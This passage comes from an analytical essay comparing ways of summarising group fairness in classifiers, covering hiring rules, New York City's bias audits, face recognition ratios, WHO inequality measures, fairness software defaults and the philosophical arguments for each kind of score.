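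They illustrate the simpler version with two classifiers and 991 groups. One group contains 1% of the population, and each of the other 990 contains 0.1%. Both classifiers accept everyone in the 1% group. The first accepts half of each remaining group, while the second accepts everyone in 495 of them and no one in the other 495. Both accept 50.5% of the population overall.

| Score | First classifier | Second classifier |
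|---|---|---|
| Size-weighted maximum | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Maximum | 0.495 | 0.505 |
| Population-weighted mean of absolute gaps | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Probabilistic unfairness with δ = 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.505 |

The gap is about 100 times larger for 99% of people under the second classifier, but the size-weighted maximum is unchanged because the 1% group still determines it. The ordinary maximum barely changes either. The population-weighted mean shows the difference as clearly as Molina and Loiseau's score does, so the example is mainly an argument against relying on either maximum. (They print δ as 0.99, but their definition gives 0.01.)

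Kearns and colleagues have a good reply, which is that larger groups can be put on the list. Together, the 495 groups that the second classifier always accepts make up 49.5% of the population and have a gap of 0.495, so their weighted gap is 0.245, close to the maximum possible value of 0.25. This works only if the list includes that combined group or a similar one, which is likely if a few attributes describe the combined group and unlikely if the 495 groups have nothing in common.

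Probabilistic unfairness can also miss a large gap in a small group. With δ = 0.01, the first classifier scores 0.005 even though the 1% group has a gap of 0.495, because the measure can leave out up to 1% of people. Small changes in δ can also reverse a ranking. In the running example, model A scores 0.05 and model B scores 0.10 with δ = 0.05, so A ranks as fairer. With δ = 0.04, the measure can no longer leave out the smallest group, and the scores become 0.20 for A and 0.12 for B, so B ranks as fairer.

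δ limits the total number of people in all the badly served groups together, so a model cannot pass by spreading severe unfairness over many small groups, as it could under the size-weighted maximum. But the score is hard to estimate when most groups have few or no members in the sample. Molina and Loiseau prove bounds that rely on rates for single attributes and on how close the attributes are to being independent, but they report that the bounds were not very effective in their experiments.

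### Separate limits for size and gap

The statistical case for size weighting weakens as datasets grow. In a sample of a million people, a group with a 1% share has 10,000 members, and the standard error of its acceptance rate is at most 0.005. An analyst could then measure a gap of 0.50 very precisely, yet a tolerance of 0.01 on the weighted gap would still allow it. A discount meant to reflect uncertainty should shrink as the uncertainty does, but a discount based on the group's share stays the same.

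The best reply is that the tolerance γ should shrink as the sample grows, because it has to allow for chance error, which also shrinks. With a hundred times as many people, the analyst could reduce γ from 0.01 to 0.001, which would limit the 1% group's gap to 0.10. But the limit for a group that is half the population would then be 0.002. Meeting that limit could greatly reduce accuracy, and few people would care about the difference it removed.

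Defenders can also drop the statistical argument and say that the number of people harmed is what matters, so 100 unfair rejections are equally bad in a large group and a small one. Foulds and colleagues accept that a utilitarian could defend the weight in this way. Critics can answer that each member of the small group then faces a much higher risk of unfair rejection, and that the group's size does not make this risk more acceptable. Data cannot settle this disagreement, which depends on moral theories discussed later.

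Using two limits instead of one would at least separate the statistical question from the moral one. An auditor could set a minimum number of people for a group to be tested and the same maximum gap for every tested group. A minimum of 400 people would cover groups as small as 4% of a sample of 10,000 or 0.04% of a sample of a million, so collecting more data would extend protection to smaller groups. However, a developer could avoid testing a group by recording only 399 of its members, so the auditor would need to publish the list of untested groups and require a reason for each.

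## Which scores do regulators, health agencies and testing bodies use?

Official rules rarely name a summary score, but most imply one. The main US hiring rules use the worst ratio between groups, and their size cutoff for small groups is a share of the population rather than a number of people. Face recognition testing bodies have considered several worst-case and average measures, and the World Health Organization (WHO) publishes weighted and unweighted averages side by side.

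### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 four US federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which cover tests, interviews and other ways of choosing employees. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) contains the current text. If a race, sex or ethnic group's selection rate is below four fifths of the highest group's rate, federal agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. For a group with selection rate r_g, the calculation is

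impact ratio = r_g / (highest selection rate of any group).

All groups pass exactly when the lowest rate is at least 0.8 times the highest. The rule therefore sets a minimum for the lowest-to-highest ratio, which is a worst-case score.

The limit has exceptions. A smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. If an employer hires five of ten men and three of ten women, for example, the ratio is 0.6, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 0.8. In such cases the agencies can look at a longer period, or at results from the same procedure elsewhere.

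The Guidelines normally apply the rule to the whole selection process first. Suppose a test passes 60% of men and 40% of women, and of those who passed, interviewers accept 40% of the men and 60% of the women. Each sex has an overall selection rate of 24%, so the ratio is 1, and the agencies would usually not examine the test, although its own ratio is 0.67.

An older edition of the Code of Federal Regulations (2000) includes the provision on small groups, under which employers should check for adverse impact at least once a year for each group that makes up at least 2% of the local labour force or of the relevant workforce. Because the labour force figure doesn't depend on who applies, an employer can't push a group below this limit by attracting fewer applicants from it. Under the Guidelines, the agencies may also infer adverse impact if an employer has kept no data and employs fewer members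 of a group than the labour market would suggest. This partly answers the objection that fairness scores reward developers for not collecting data.

The Guidelines may not last much longer. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion of 9 June, concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they hold employers liable for unequal effects alone and push them towards race-based decisions. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations.

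The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, plans to rescind the Guidelines' interpretive parts. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the commission projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. On that timetable, the Guidelines would stay in force until the end of 2026.

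Rescission would not end lawsuits over unequal selection rates, because Title VII of the Civil Rights Act itself allows them. Private plaintiffs and state agencies could continue to sue, and courts might still consult the old Guidelines. But the Office of Legal Counsel also wants to make such cases harder to win, for example by presuming that employers' requirements are related to the job.

### New York City's bias audits

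New York City's Local Law 144 applies a similar ratio to software that helps employers choose candidates. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it within the past year and the employer has published the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and sets out the calculation in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). Auditors divide each group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group, separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

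DCWP's first example describes a tool that screens résumés. By sex, the lowest ratio is 0.98, and by race and ethnicity it is 0.84. Among the 14 intersectional subgroups, white men have the highest selection rate, with 215 of 412 selected, or 52.2%. Native American women have the lowest, with 7 of 17, or 41.2%. Their impact ratio is

0.412 / 0.522 = 0.789.

The tool passes the four-fifths test by sex and by race, but fails it when the auditor groups people by both at once. However, Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. Employers must publish the ratio for each group, but they can keep using a tool with a low ratio unless other discrimination law prohibits it.

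Some tools give candidates a score instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This can miss unfairness at the cutoff an employer uses. Suppose half of each of two equally large groups score above the median, but 8% of one group and 2% of the other are in the top 5% overall. The published ratio would be 1, but if the employer interviewed only the top 5%, the ratio for interviews would be 0.25.

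The law defines its categories by reference to the EEO-1, a form on which larger employers must report the race and sex of their staff to the federal government. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to abolish the form. If it does, the city will probably have to rewrite its definition.

### Leaving out groups under 2%

After public comments on its second draft, DCWP added a provision that lets an auditor leave a group out of the impact ratios if the group makes up less than 2% of the audit data. The published summary must still give the auditor's reason, the number of applicants in the group and its selection rate.

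In the résumé example, 2% of the 2,571 applicants is about 51 people, so the auditor may leave out three subgroups: Native American women (17 people), Native American men (24) and Pacific Islander women (32). The lowest remaining selection rate is 42.0%, for Black men, which gives a ratio of 0.806. Leaving out these 73 people, under 3% of the sample, raises the lowest reported ratio from just below four fifths to just above it.

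If the auditor removes a group from the whole calculation, the worst ratio (the lowest rate divided by the highest) can only rise or stay the same, because the lowest remaining rate is at least as high as before and the highest is no higher. A vendor that wants a good result therefore has a reason to use the provision whenever it can.

There is a reasonable statistical case for using it here. If the tool had selected one more Native American woman, the group's ratio would have risen from 0.79 to 0.90. The standard error of the group's selection rate is 12 percentage points, slightly more than the 11-point gap with white men.

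But a group's share of the data is a poor guide to whether the group is too small to measure. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out a group of 1,999 people, even though its selection rate would have a standard error of only about 1 percentage point. In DCWP's second example, which has 168 people in the intersectional table, the auditor must include two groups that have four people each, because each group makes up 2.4% of the data.

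One of those groups, Pacific Islander men, ties for the highest scoring rate, with three of its four members above the median. The lowest ratio in the table is 0.33, for Asian women. If the fourth Pacific Islander man had also scored above the median, his group's rate would have been 100%, and the ratio for Asian women would have dropped to 0.25 with no change in their own results. A small group can therefore distort the lowest ratio by having the highest rate as well as by having the lowest.

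The city's 2% is also a share of the tool's applicants, while the federal 2% is a share of the local labour force. If a group makes up 5% of the labour force but only 1% of applicants, the federal Guidelines would still require an annual check, whereas an auditor could leave the group out under Local Law 144. This is a weakness in the city's rule if few members of the group apply because of how the employer recruits.

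### How the audits work in practice

In the first large check, *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators looked at the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the rule covers a tool. It does so only if the tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules human conclusions. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool isn't covered, or is breaking the law.

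For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed people who worked within the audit system and concluded that the law had not created an effective system, partly because it left key terms unclear. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) built software to carry out the audits. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, they list the impact ratio, the reliability of the data and the range of people the data covers among the areas that need attention.

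Enforcement has been weak too. A New York State Comptroller's audit in December 2025 called it "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints and checked compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The law is still in force, and DLA Piper expects stricter enforcement.

Even a careful audit can hide differences between employers, because the rule lets auditors combine data from several of them. An employer that has used the tool can rely on a combined audit only if it contributed data. Suppose two employers each assess 500 men and 500 women with the same tool. The first selects 50% of the men and 30% of the women, and the second does the reverse. Each has an impact ratio of 0.60, but in the combined data both sexes have a selection rate of 40%, so the published ratio is 1. The opposite gaps cancel because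 pooling averages the signed gaps across employers before the auditor looks for the worst group.

Missing demographic data adds to the uncertainty. In DCWP's first example, the sex or race of another 250 people was unknown, more than three times the number of people in the three smallest subgroups combined. The auditor must report how many such people there are but leaves them out of every rate.

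### Ratios in face recognition

Face recognition systems often check whether two photographs show the same person. A false match occurs when the system matches photographs of two different people, and a false non-match occurs when it fails to match two photographs of the same person. False matches can be extremely rare, but in a 2019 study the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that their rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. When rates are this low, ratios are more informative than differences. If the false match rate is 1 in 100,000 in one group and 1 in 1,000 in another, the second rate is 100 times the first, but the difference is less than a tenth of a percentage point.

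NIST's report IR 8429, *Summarizing Demographic Differentials* (2022), considers ways to reduce an algorithm's error rates across groups to one figure. Its candidates include the highest group's error rate divided by the lowest, the highest divided by an average over the groups, and the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. ISO/IEC 19795-10, an international standard on measuring demographic differences in biometric systems, followed in 2024. *Sum of Group Error Differences* (Elobaid, Ramoly and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers had still not agreed on a measure.

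For error rates x_1 to x_K with an average of x̄, the Gini coefficient is half the mean difference between pairs of groups, divided by x̄:

G = Σ |x_i − x_j| / (K(K − 1) x̄),

where the sum counts each pair once. It is 0 if all groups have the same error rate and 1 if one group has all the errors. (This version includes a correction for small numbers of groups.) A measure called GARBE takes a weighted sum of the Gini coefficients for false matches and false non-matches.

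Dividing by the lowest rate makes a score unstable because that rate may be based on only a few errors. Suppose a tester makes a million comparisons in each of five groups and finds 12, 10, 9 and 8 false matches in the first four. The table shows how the scores depend on the number in the fifth.

| False matches in the fifth group | Highest / lowest | Highest / geometric mean | Highest / ordinary mean | Gini coefficient |
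|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 1.57 | 1.43 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.70 | 1.46 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 12 | 1.96 | 1.50 | 0.30 |
| 0 | Undefined | Undefined | 1.54 | 0.33 |

A change of two false matches in a million comparisons triples the first ratio, from 4 to 12, although the group with the most errors is no worse off. Using the geometric mean, the fifth root of the product of the five rates, reduces the problem, but this mean is zero if any group has no errors. The ordinary mean and the Gini coefficient are still usable in that case. In hiring, the four-fifths rule mostly avoids this problem because it divides by the highest selection rate, which is rarely near zero.

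Unlike the ratio of highest to lowest, the Gini coefficient uses every group, but it can rank systems strangely. Suppose one of five groups has ten times the error rate of the other four. The coefficient is 0.64 and the ratio is 10. If four groups have the high rate and only one has the low rate, the ratio is still 10, but the coefficient falls to 0.22 because the average error rate is much higher and most groups are now alike. The coefficient therefore ranks the second system as fairer, though few people would agree.

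Another measure, called FDR, combines the largest differences between groups in false match rate and in false non-match rate. When the two differences are weighted equally, false matches have little effect on the score. If false match rates range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, and false non-match rates from 1% to 2%, the hundredfold difference in false match rates contributes only about a tenth as much to the score as the twofold difference in false non-match rates.

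Elobaid and colleagues propose comparing each group with the rate for the full dataset instead:

|1 − group's false match rate / overall rate| + |1 − group's false non-match rate / overall rate|.

They then average this over the groups, which gives a group-weighted mean of relative gaps. The measure can handle a group with no errors, which adds 1 for each type of error, while a group with ten times the overall rate adds 9. It counts better-than-average performance as bias, as they intended.

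The overall rate also includes comparisons between people from different groups. Many evaluations compare people only with others of the same sex, race or age. Elobaid and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic because an impostor may come from any group. The choice of test pairs can therefore change the measured gaps between groups before anyone combines them into one score.

### Two versions of the same measure in health

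The WHO's Health Equity Assessment Toolkit, free software for studying health inequality within countries, offers the clearest official version of the choice between people and groups. For categories with no natural order, such as regions, one of its measures is the mean difference from mean. If y_g is the rate in group g, p_g is the group's share of the population and μ is the national average, the two forms are:

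- **Unweighted:** (1/K) Σ |y_g − μ|
- **Weighted:** Σ p_g |y_g − μ|

These are the group-weighted and population-weighted means of absolute gaps. In both forms, the national average itself normally weights regions by population.

The two forms can disagree about whether inequality is growing. Consider an invented country with five regions and their vaccination rates in two years.

| Region's share of population | Vaccinated, first year | Vaccinated, later year |
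|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 94% |
| 30% | 86% | 80% |
| 15% | 80% | 78% |
| 4% | 60% | 75% |
| 1% | 40% | 70% |
| National average | 85.6% | 86.4% |
| Unweighted mean difference | 16.3 points | 10.0 points |
| Weighted mean difference | 4.6 points | 7.6 points |

The unweighted measure falls by more than a third because the two smallest regions catch up. The weighted measure rises by almost two thirds because the three largest regions, where 95% of people live, move further from the average. A minister could truthfully report either trend, but a reader who saw both would know that small regions had gained while differences between large ones had grown.

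The toolkit also has weighted and unweighted versions of the mean difference from the best-performing group. No group can do better than the best one, so the gaps cannot cancel, and their population-weighted mean is the best group's rate minus the national average. In the first year it is 90 − 85.6 = 4.4 points, which means that another 4.4% of the population would be vaccinated if every region matched the best one. The unweighted version can't be interpreted this way.

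The WHO also uses an index of disparity, which is the mean difference from mean as a percentage of the national average. In the first year it is 19% unweighted and 5% weighted. The choice of weights matters far more here than the choice between an absolute and a relative measure, and it depends on value judgements that can't be derived from the formulas.

### What fairness software returns

Many developers get their fairness score from a software library, often with its default settings. Fairlearn's default is the largest difference between any two groups. Fairlearn can also compare each group with the whole population, but the score is still the largest difference.

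Equalised odds requires every group to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. Fairlearn's score for it finds the largest difference between groups in each rate and, by default, returns the larger of the two. If the differences are 0.20 and 0.03, the score is 0.20, and halving the smaller difference would not change it.

AI Fairness 360, a toolkit that IBM created, works differently. The user sorts groups into "privileged" and "unprivileged", and many of its standard measures compare the pooled rates of the two sides. Pooling is equivalent to taking a population-weighted mean of signed gaps. For selection rates, the pooled rate of the unprivileged groups is Σ n_g r_g / Σ n_g, and subtracting it from the privileged rate r gives

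r − Σ n_g r_g / Σ n_g = Σ n_g (r − r_g) / Σ n_g.

Suppose model A from the earlier sections makes hiring decisions, selecting 80% of the reference group and 78%, 75% and 60% of the groups of 8,000, 1,500 and 500. Fairlearn's default gives 0.20. AI Fairness 360 gives −0.0335 if the user pools the three groups; the result is negative because it subtracts in the other direction. Both tools call their result a demographic or statistical parity difference, so a reader could easily attribute the sixfold difference in size to the models instead of the method.

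Aequitas, an audit toolkit that began at the University of Chicago, reports a ratio comparing each group with a reference group. By default it accepts ratios between 0.8 and 1.25, which is similar to applying the four-fifths rule in both directions. A model fails if any group is outside this range, so the overall verdict depends on the worst group's ratio.

### The measures applied to one hiring tool

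DCWP's résumé example has enough detail to calculate most of these measures on the same data. The second column of figures leaves out the three subgroups under 2%.

| Measure | All 14 subgroups | 11 subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest impact ratio (hiring rules) | 0.789 | 0.806 |
| Largest difference (Fairlearn's default) | 0.110 | 0.101 |
| Gini coefficient (face recognition) | 0.044 | 0.046 |
| Unweighted mean difference from mean (WHO) | 0.035 | 0.036 |
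| Weighted mean difference from mean (WHO) | 0.037 | 0.038 |

Leaving out the small subgroups makes the tool look fairer by the two worst-case measures and slightly less fair by the three averages. Two of the three subgroups had selection rates close to the overall rate, so including them lowered the average unfairness, while the third was the worst case.

All these practices calculate a separate rate for each group, and most compare it with the overall rate or the best group's rate. They differ mainly in how they treat group size. The hiring rules use size as a cut-off, so groups above it count fully and groups below it may not count at all. Fairlearn and the face recognition ratios ignore size, while the WHO's weighted measures and the pooled comparisons in AI Fairness 360 use it as a weight. None of these practices uses Kearns and colleagues' size-weighted maximum as its standard measure,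 although that score has influenced research.

Worst-case measures are most common where someone may be held responsible for how a particular group is treated, as in hiring. The WHO's averages suit tracking a whole country over time, because one small region's bad year could dominate the trend in a worst-case measure. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the number of applicants and the selection rate for every group, so anyone can calculate a different measure, which they couldn't do from a single score.

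## What view of fairness does each score express?

Whether a score should count people or groups is a moral question, and the official practices above differ on it. There is a serious argument for each of the three scores. The population-weighted mean counts each person's disadvantage equally, the group-weighted mean counts each group equally, and the maximum gives priority to the group with the strongest complaint.

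### Counting people or counting groups

The argument for the population-weighted mean is that it counts each person equally. In the running example, it is 0.0335, which is the gap someone should expect if they were equally likely to be any of the 10,000 people. The group-weighted mean gives a member of the group of 500 people 16 times the weight of a member of the group of 8,000, and it is hard to see why one person's missed diagnosis should matter 16 times as much as another's.

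The group-weighted mean gives every group equal weight, whatever its size. In *Implicit Value Judgments in the Measurement of Health Inequalities*, Harper, King and colleagues (2010) ask why the size of each group should matter if we have already decided that equality between racial groups is a priority. They compare the choice between weighting groups equally and weighting people equally to the US Congress, where the Senate gives each state equal weight and the House of Representatives gives each person equal weight. They also ask, on the other side, why each of the 20,000 residents of Lamoille County, Vermont, should count 500 times as much as each of the 10 million residents of Los Angeles County.

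Harper and colleagues argue that choosing a measure commits a researcher to one of these answers, often without the researcher saying so. They don't say which answer is right. Using equal weights also means assuming that a group's importance stays fixed. If a state's share of the national population fell from 25% to 0.25%, an unweighted measure would still give it the same influence.

Their main example is less convincing than the argument, because the two measures it compares differ in more than their weights. Between 1969–73 and 1999–2003, inequality in life expectancy between US counties rose by 21.2% on an unweighted measure and fell by 10.4% on a population-weighted one. The unweighted measure compares each county with the county that has the highest life expectancy, while the weighted one uses logarithms to compare counties with the national average. The highest county figure rose from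 85.0 to 96.1 years, probably by chance in a very small county, while the average county gained only about 6 years.

Weighted by population, the first measure would still have risen, from about 16 to about 20, so the disagreement comes from the reference and the formula. Weights alone can reverse a trend, as in the vaccination example, but they don't in the county data.

### The strongest complaint

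The best support for the maximum comes from the philosopher Larry Temkin. In *Inequality*, Temkin (2001) holds that it is unfair, and therefore bad, for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own, and that those who are worse off have a complaint. It can seem especially unfair for a few people to bear all of their society's inequality while everyone else lives normally. An auditor who shares this reaction has a reason to look for the largest gap.

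The number of people with a complaint also seems to matter, but it isn't obvious in which direction. Temkin compares three situations in which the distance between the better off and the worse off is the same, but the worse off are a few people, half the population or nearly everyone. He finds good reasons for three different rankings:

- **Better and better:** when only a few people are worse off, they seem singled out, and the others could help them at little cost.
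- **Worse, then better:** the first and last situations are both close to complete equality.
- **Worse and worse:** more and more people have a complaint. When Temkin asks audiences for the worst periods of inequality in history, they often name medieval Europe, with its few nobles and many peasants.

We can match each ranking to a score. Suppose ten equally large groups each have a true positive rate of either 0.80 or 0.60.

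| Score | One group at 0.60 | Five groups at 0.60 | Nine groups at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst group's gap from the average | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Mean gap over all pairs | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mean gap from the best group | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Largest gap from the best group | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The first three rows reproduce Temkin's three rankings in order. The first and last rows both use the maximum, but only the first reflects the idea that a group has the strongest complaint when it alone is behind. The maximum measured from the best group is the same whether one group or nine are behind. Choosing the reference is therefore as much a moral choice as choosing between a mean and a maximum.

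Harper and colleagues make the same point with smoking rates of 50%, 40%, 30% and 10% in four groups. If the third group's rate rises from 30% to 40%, average relative inequality rises by 11% when measured against the best group but falls by 7% when measured against the population average. Nobody's health has improved, so a health agency would probably not want to report the 7% fall as progress.

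Temkin identifies at least twelve such strands in our thinking about equality, and some of them conflict. He also gives a reason not to rely too much on the sense that singling out a few people is the worst kind of unfairness. He suspects that this sense helps explain why people took so long to recognise discrimination against women, who are half the population. *Complaints and Inequality* (2002) turns Temkin's principles into axioms and derives a new class of inequality indices from them, so complaints can be measured precisely once someone has decided which ones count.

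### How badly off, or how far behind?

The maximum also resembles the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which requires a society's institutions to make the prospects of its worst-off group as good as possible. Philosophers often call this kind of rule maximin. Temkin points out that it concerns how well the worst off fare, not how they fare relative to others. It would allow an enormous increase in inequality if that slightly improved the prospects of the worst off. Even so, people often interpret it as highly egalitarian, as Barrett notes.

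Rawls's principle therefore supports improving the worst group's outcome, as Diana and colleagues' minimax training does, but does not directly support shrinking the largest gap. In the kidney study, selecting on the maximum more than halved the largest gap, but almost nothing improved by Rawls's standard because the worst-served group's estimated true positive rate hardly changed.

The Priority View is less extreme. Parfit (1997), in *Equality and Priority*, defines it as the view that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. He compares badly off people to people at high altitude, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody were lower down. Similarly, helping a badly off person is urgent whether or not anyone else is better off. The view gives equality no value in itself, so it avoids the levelling-down objection. It also allows a large enough benefit to the better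 off to outweigh a small one to the worse off.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* formalises prioritarianism by applying a strictly increasing, strictly concave function to each person's well-being and adding up the results, so each further gain to a person counts for less. We can apply a similar rule to group error rates by taking their population-weighted generalised mean with a power p above 1. If the reference group's error rate is 20%, model A's error rates are 22%, 25% and 40%, and model B's are 25%, 30% and 32%. A scores better at every whole-number power from 1 to 6, and B scores better from 7 upwards. Someone could give substantial priority to badly served groups and still prefer A, because A makes fewer errors for the 8,000 people in the largest group.

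In *Relative Priority*, Buchak defends a view between Parfit's and Temkin's. On this view, the good of the worse off counts for more because they are worse off than others, but inequality is not bad in itself. The closest score is an ordered weighted average, which weights groups by rank.

### Why groups are not like persons

Temkin, Parfit and Buchak write about individuals, but a group's gap does not describe how any one member fares. If the true positive rate is 0.60 in one group and 0.80 in the reference group, the model misses 40 of every 100 patients with the disease in the first group and 20 of every 100 in the second. Missed patients in both groups are equally badly off in this respect, so someone who applied the Priority View to the diagnosis alone would count missed patients and ignore their groups.

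Groups would matter to that person only if their members tended to be worse off in other ways, for example because they were poorer and a late diagnosis did them more harm. This justifies giving extra weight to disadvantaged groups, but not to groups just because they are small. The group-weighted mean gives a small, wealthy group the same extra weight as a small, poor one. The maximum can also single out the wrong group, since the group with the largest gap on one model may be better off than most in everything else.

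One answer is to treat the gap as a difference in risk. Before the test, every member of the badly served group faces a higher chance of a missed diagnosis, so each of them can complain, including those whose disease the model later detects. This makes the analogy with complaints much better, but members differ in risk. In a group with a gap of 0.10, half the members could have no gap and the other half a gap of 0.20. The average would then overstate the first half's complaint and understate the second's.

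### Testing the scores against simple requirements

The scores also differ in how they respond when an analyst divides a group. Dividing the best-served group lowered the group-weighted mean in an earlier example, and dividing a badly served group raises it. Suppose three groups have gaps of 0, 0 and 0.12, which gives a group-weighted mean of 0.04. If the third group is split in two and both halves have a gap of 0.12, the group-weighted mean rises to 0.06, while the population-weighted mean and the maximum stay the same.

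A defender of the group-weighted mean can reply that analysts should not be free to change the list of groups. Senators represent states because states have their own political standing, and nobody can gain influence by simply redrawing state borders. This reply works for a score with a fixed, publicly justified list of groups, but not for intersectional audits, where the number of groups depends on how finely the analyst divides age or race.

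The maximum ignores improvements for any group but the worst-off. The population-weighted mean barely rises when a severe harm falls on very few people. If ten groups start with no gap and the model then stops working for one that makes up 0.5% of the population, giving it a gap of 0.60, the population-weighted mean rises to only 0.003, while the group-weighted mean rises to 0.06 and the maximum to 0.60.

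Measures also differ in whether the same improvement counts for more in a worse-off group. In Harper and colleagues' smoking example, a 10-point drop in either the highest-smoking or the second-highest-smoking group lowers the average gap from the best group by 11%. They call such a measure utilitarian because it makes no difference who improves. Their logarithmic measure falls by 16% when the highest-smoking group improves but by 5% when the second-highest does, so they call it prioritarian.

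| Requirement | Population-weighted mean | Group-weighted mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing a group into parts with the same gap changes nothing | Yes | No | Yes |
| Narrowing any group's gap improves the score | Yes | Yes | Only the largest |
| A severe harm to a tiny group is clearly visible | No | Depends on the number of groups | Yes |
| An improvement counts for more in a worse-off group | No | No | Only in the worst-off |
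| Making the reference group worse off does not improve the score | No | No | No |

All three scores fail the last requirement in the table, because lowering the reference group's rate narrows every gap.

Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, asks which scores are possible if we impose several such requirements together. Cousins works with each group's average loss instead of its gap, and calls the combined score "malfare", the opposite of welfare. Most of the axioms come from welfare economics:

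1. Raising any group's loss makes the score worse.
2. Relabelling the groups, along with their weights, changes nothing.
3. The score has no sudden jumps.
4. If a group has the same loss under two models, its level doesn't affect which model scores better.
5. Multiplying every loss by the same number multiplies the score by that number.
6. If every group has a loss of 1, the score is 1.

Cousins proves that only generalised means satisfy all of these axioms. Under a further axiom, moving losses closer to their average without changing that average must never make the score worse. This requires a power p of at least 1.

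The axioms rule out some scores from the wider family. A threshold share fails the first axiom because a gap can grow without crossing the threshold, and variance fails it because raising a low loss can make the groups' losses more alike. The maximum is the limit of the family as p grows, but it fails the first and fourth axioms. If both models have a loss of 0.40 on one group and lower losses on every other group, the maximum is the same for both, however much those lower losses differ.

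However, the axioms allow any weights, so both means of losses satisfy them with p = 1. Cousins concedes that weights may seem contrary to fairness, but points out that population weights keep the score constant when a group is split into subgroups with equal losses. Anyone who requires this property has a reason to weight by population. The axioms also don't determine p, which sets how much priority the worst-off groups get.

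Cousins trained classifiers on the Adult income data to minimize population-weighted malfare across five racial groups. As p rose, training errors generally rose for white and Asian people and fell for the other groups. The Black group, 9.6% of the sample, improved first. The Native American group had higher errors than the Black group but made up only 1% of the sample, and it improved sharply only at larger values of p. Overfitting also increased with p, because the objective depended more on small groups.

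A population-weighted generalised mean of losses with a moderate p does better on the table's requirements than any of the three scores. It doesn't change when a group is split, responds to every group, gives more weight to larger losses and doesn't reward harm to the reference group. It makes severe harm to a few people easier to see. If the group with 0.5% of the population had a loss of 0.60 and everyone else had none, the score with p = 2 would be 0.042, compared with 0.003 for the ordinary mean. But someone still has to choose p, and the score is harder to explain to the public than an average or a largest gap.

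### Which groups should be on the list?

All these arguments assume that we know which groups to compare. Kong (2022), in *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, argues that defining fairness as parity between subgroups gives us no good way to choose them. If every combination of attributes counts, the analyst must keep dividing until each group is a single individual. Thirty yes-or-no attributes give more than a billion subgroups, most of them nearly or completely empty. If the analyst stops earlier, the stopping point looks arbitrary. Stopping too early is also how audits that checked race and sex separately missed unfairness to Black women.

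The first half of this dilemma is a problem for all three scores. Suppose every patient with the disease is a separate group, the reference rate is 0.80, and negative gaps count as zero. Each missed patient then has a gap of 0.80. The maximum is 0.80 for any model that misses anyone, and both means are 0.80 times the share of patients missed. Dividing groups more finely can reveal hidden unfairness, but at this extreme the scores measure overall error and contain no information about the differences by race or sex that the audit was looking for.

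Kong argues against limiting an audit to attributes that the law protects, because the law can be late. Protection against discrimination based on sexual orientation and gender identity, for example, is relatively new. Kearns and colleagues include only subgroups large enough for reliable statistics, but Kong objects that a group may be small in the data because of the very oppression that the audit should detect. Some groups don't appear in the data at all. Airport body scanners have required staff to select "male" or "female" for each traveller, so they produce no false alarm rate for nonbinary people.

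A better reply is that a list of groups can be incomplete without being arbitrary. In one of Kong's examples, a hiring algorithm favours Asian men with work visas and degrees from East Coast universities over Asian men who are US citizens with degrees from the West Coast. A company could reasonably audit by race and gender, where it has evidence of a long history of discrimination, and leave out university location until similar evidence appears. Kong argues that intersectional fairness should focus on systems of oppression such as racism and sexism instead of on attributes, which suggests a reason for choosing some groups over others. People will still disagree about borderline cases, but they can use evidence to argue their side. The reply is weakest for groups that nobody has recorded, since there may be no evidence about them.

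Kong also denies that equal rates are always fair. Suppose 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a philosophy graduate programme. Equal admission rates of one third would admit ten white men and one Black woman, which preserves the shortage of Black women in the field. Kong argues that the programme may need to admit Black women at a higher rate. Rejected applicants could object that they are bearing the burden of a disadvantage they did not cause. The scores cannot settle that dispute, but choosing how a score treats negative gaps means taking a side in it. If the programme admitted ten white men and two Black women, a score that uses absolute gaps would count a gap of 0.33 as unfairness, while a score that sets negative gaps to zero would count none.

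### Can guidelines settle the choice?

Monnier and colleagues advise analysts to decide which pattern of disparity would be most objectionable, and then to choose a score that penalises that pattern.

| Pattern to avoid | Suggested scores |
|---|---|
| One subgroup far from all the others | Largest gap from the average, or share of pairwise gaps above a high limit |
| Two or more blocks with different outcomes | Sum of gaps from the average, or share of those gaps above a low limit |
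| Small differences between nearly all subgroups | Sum of pairwise gaps, or share of pairwise gaps above a low limit |

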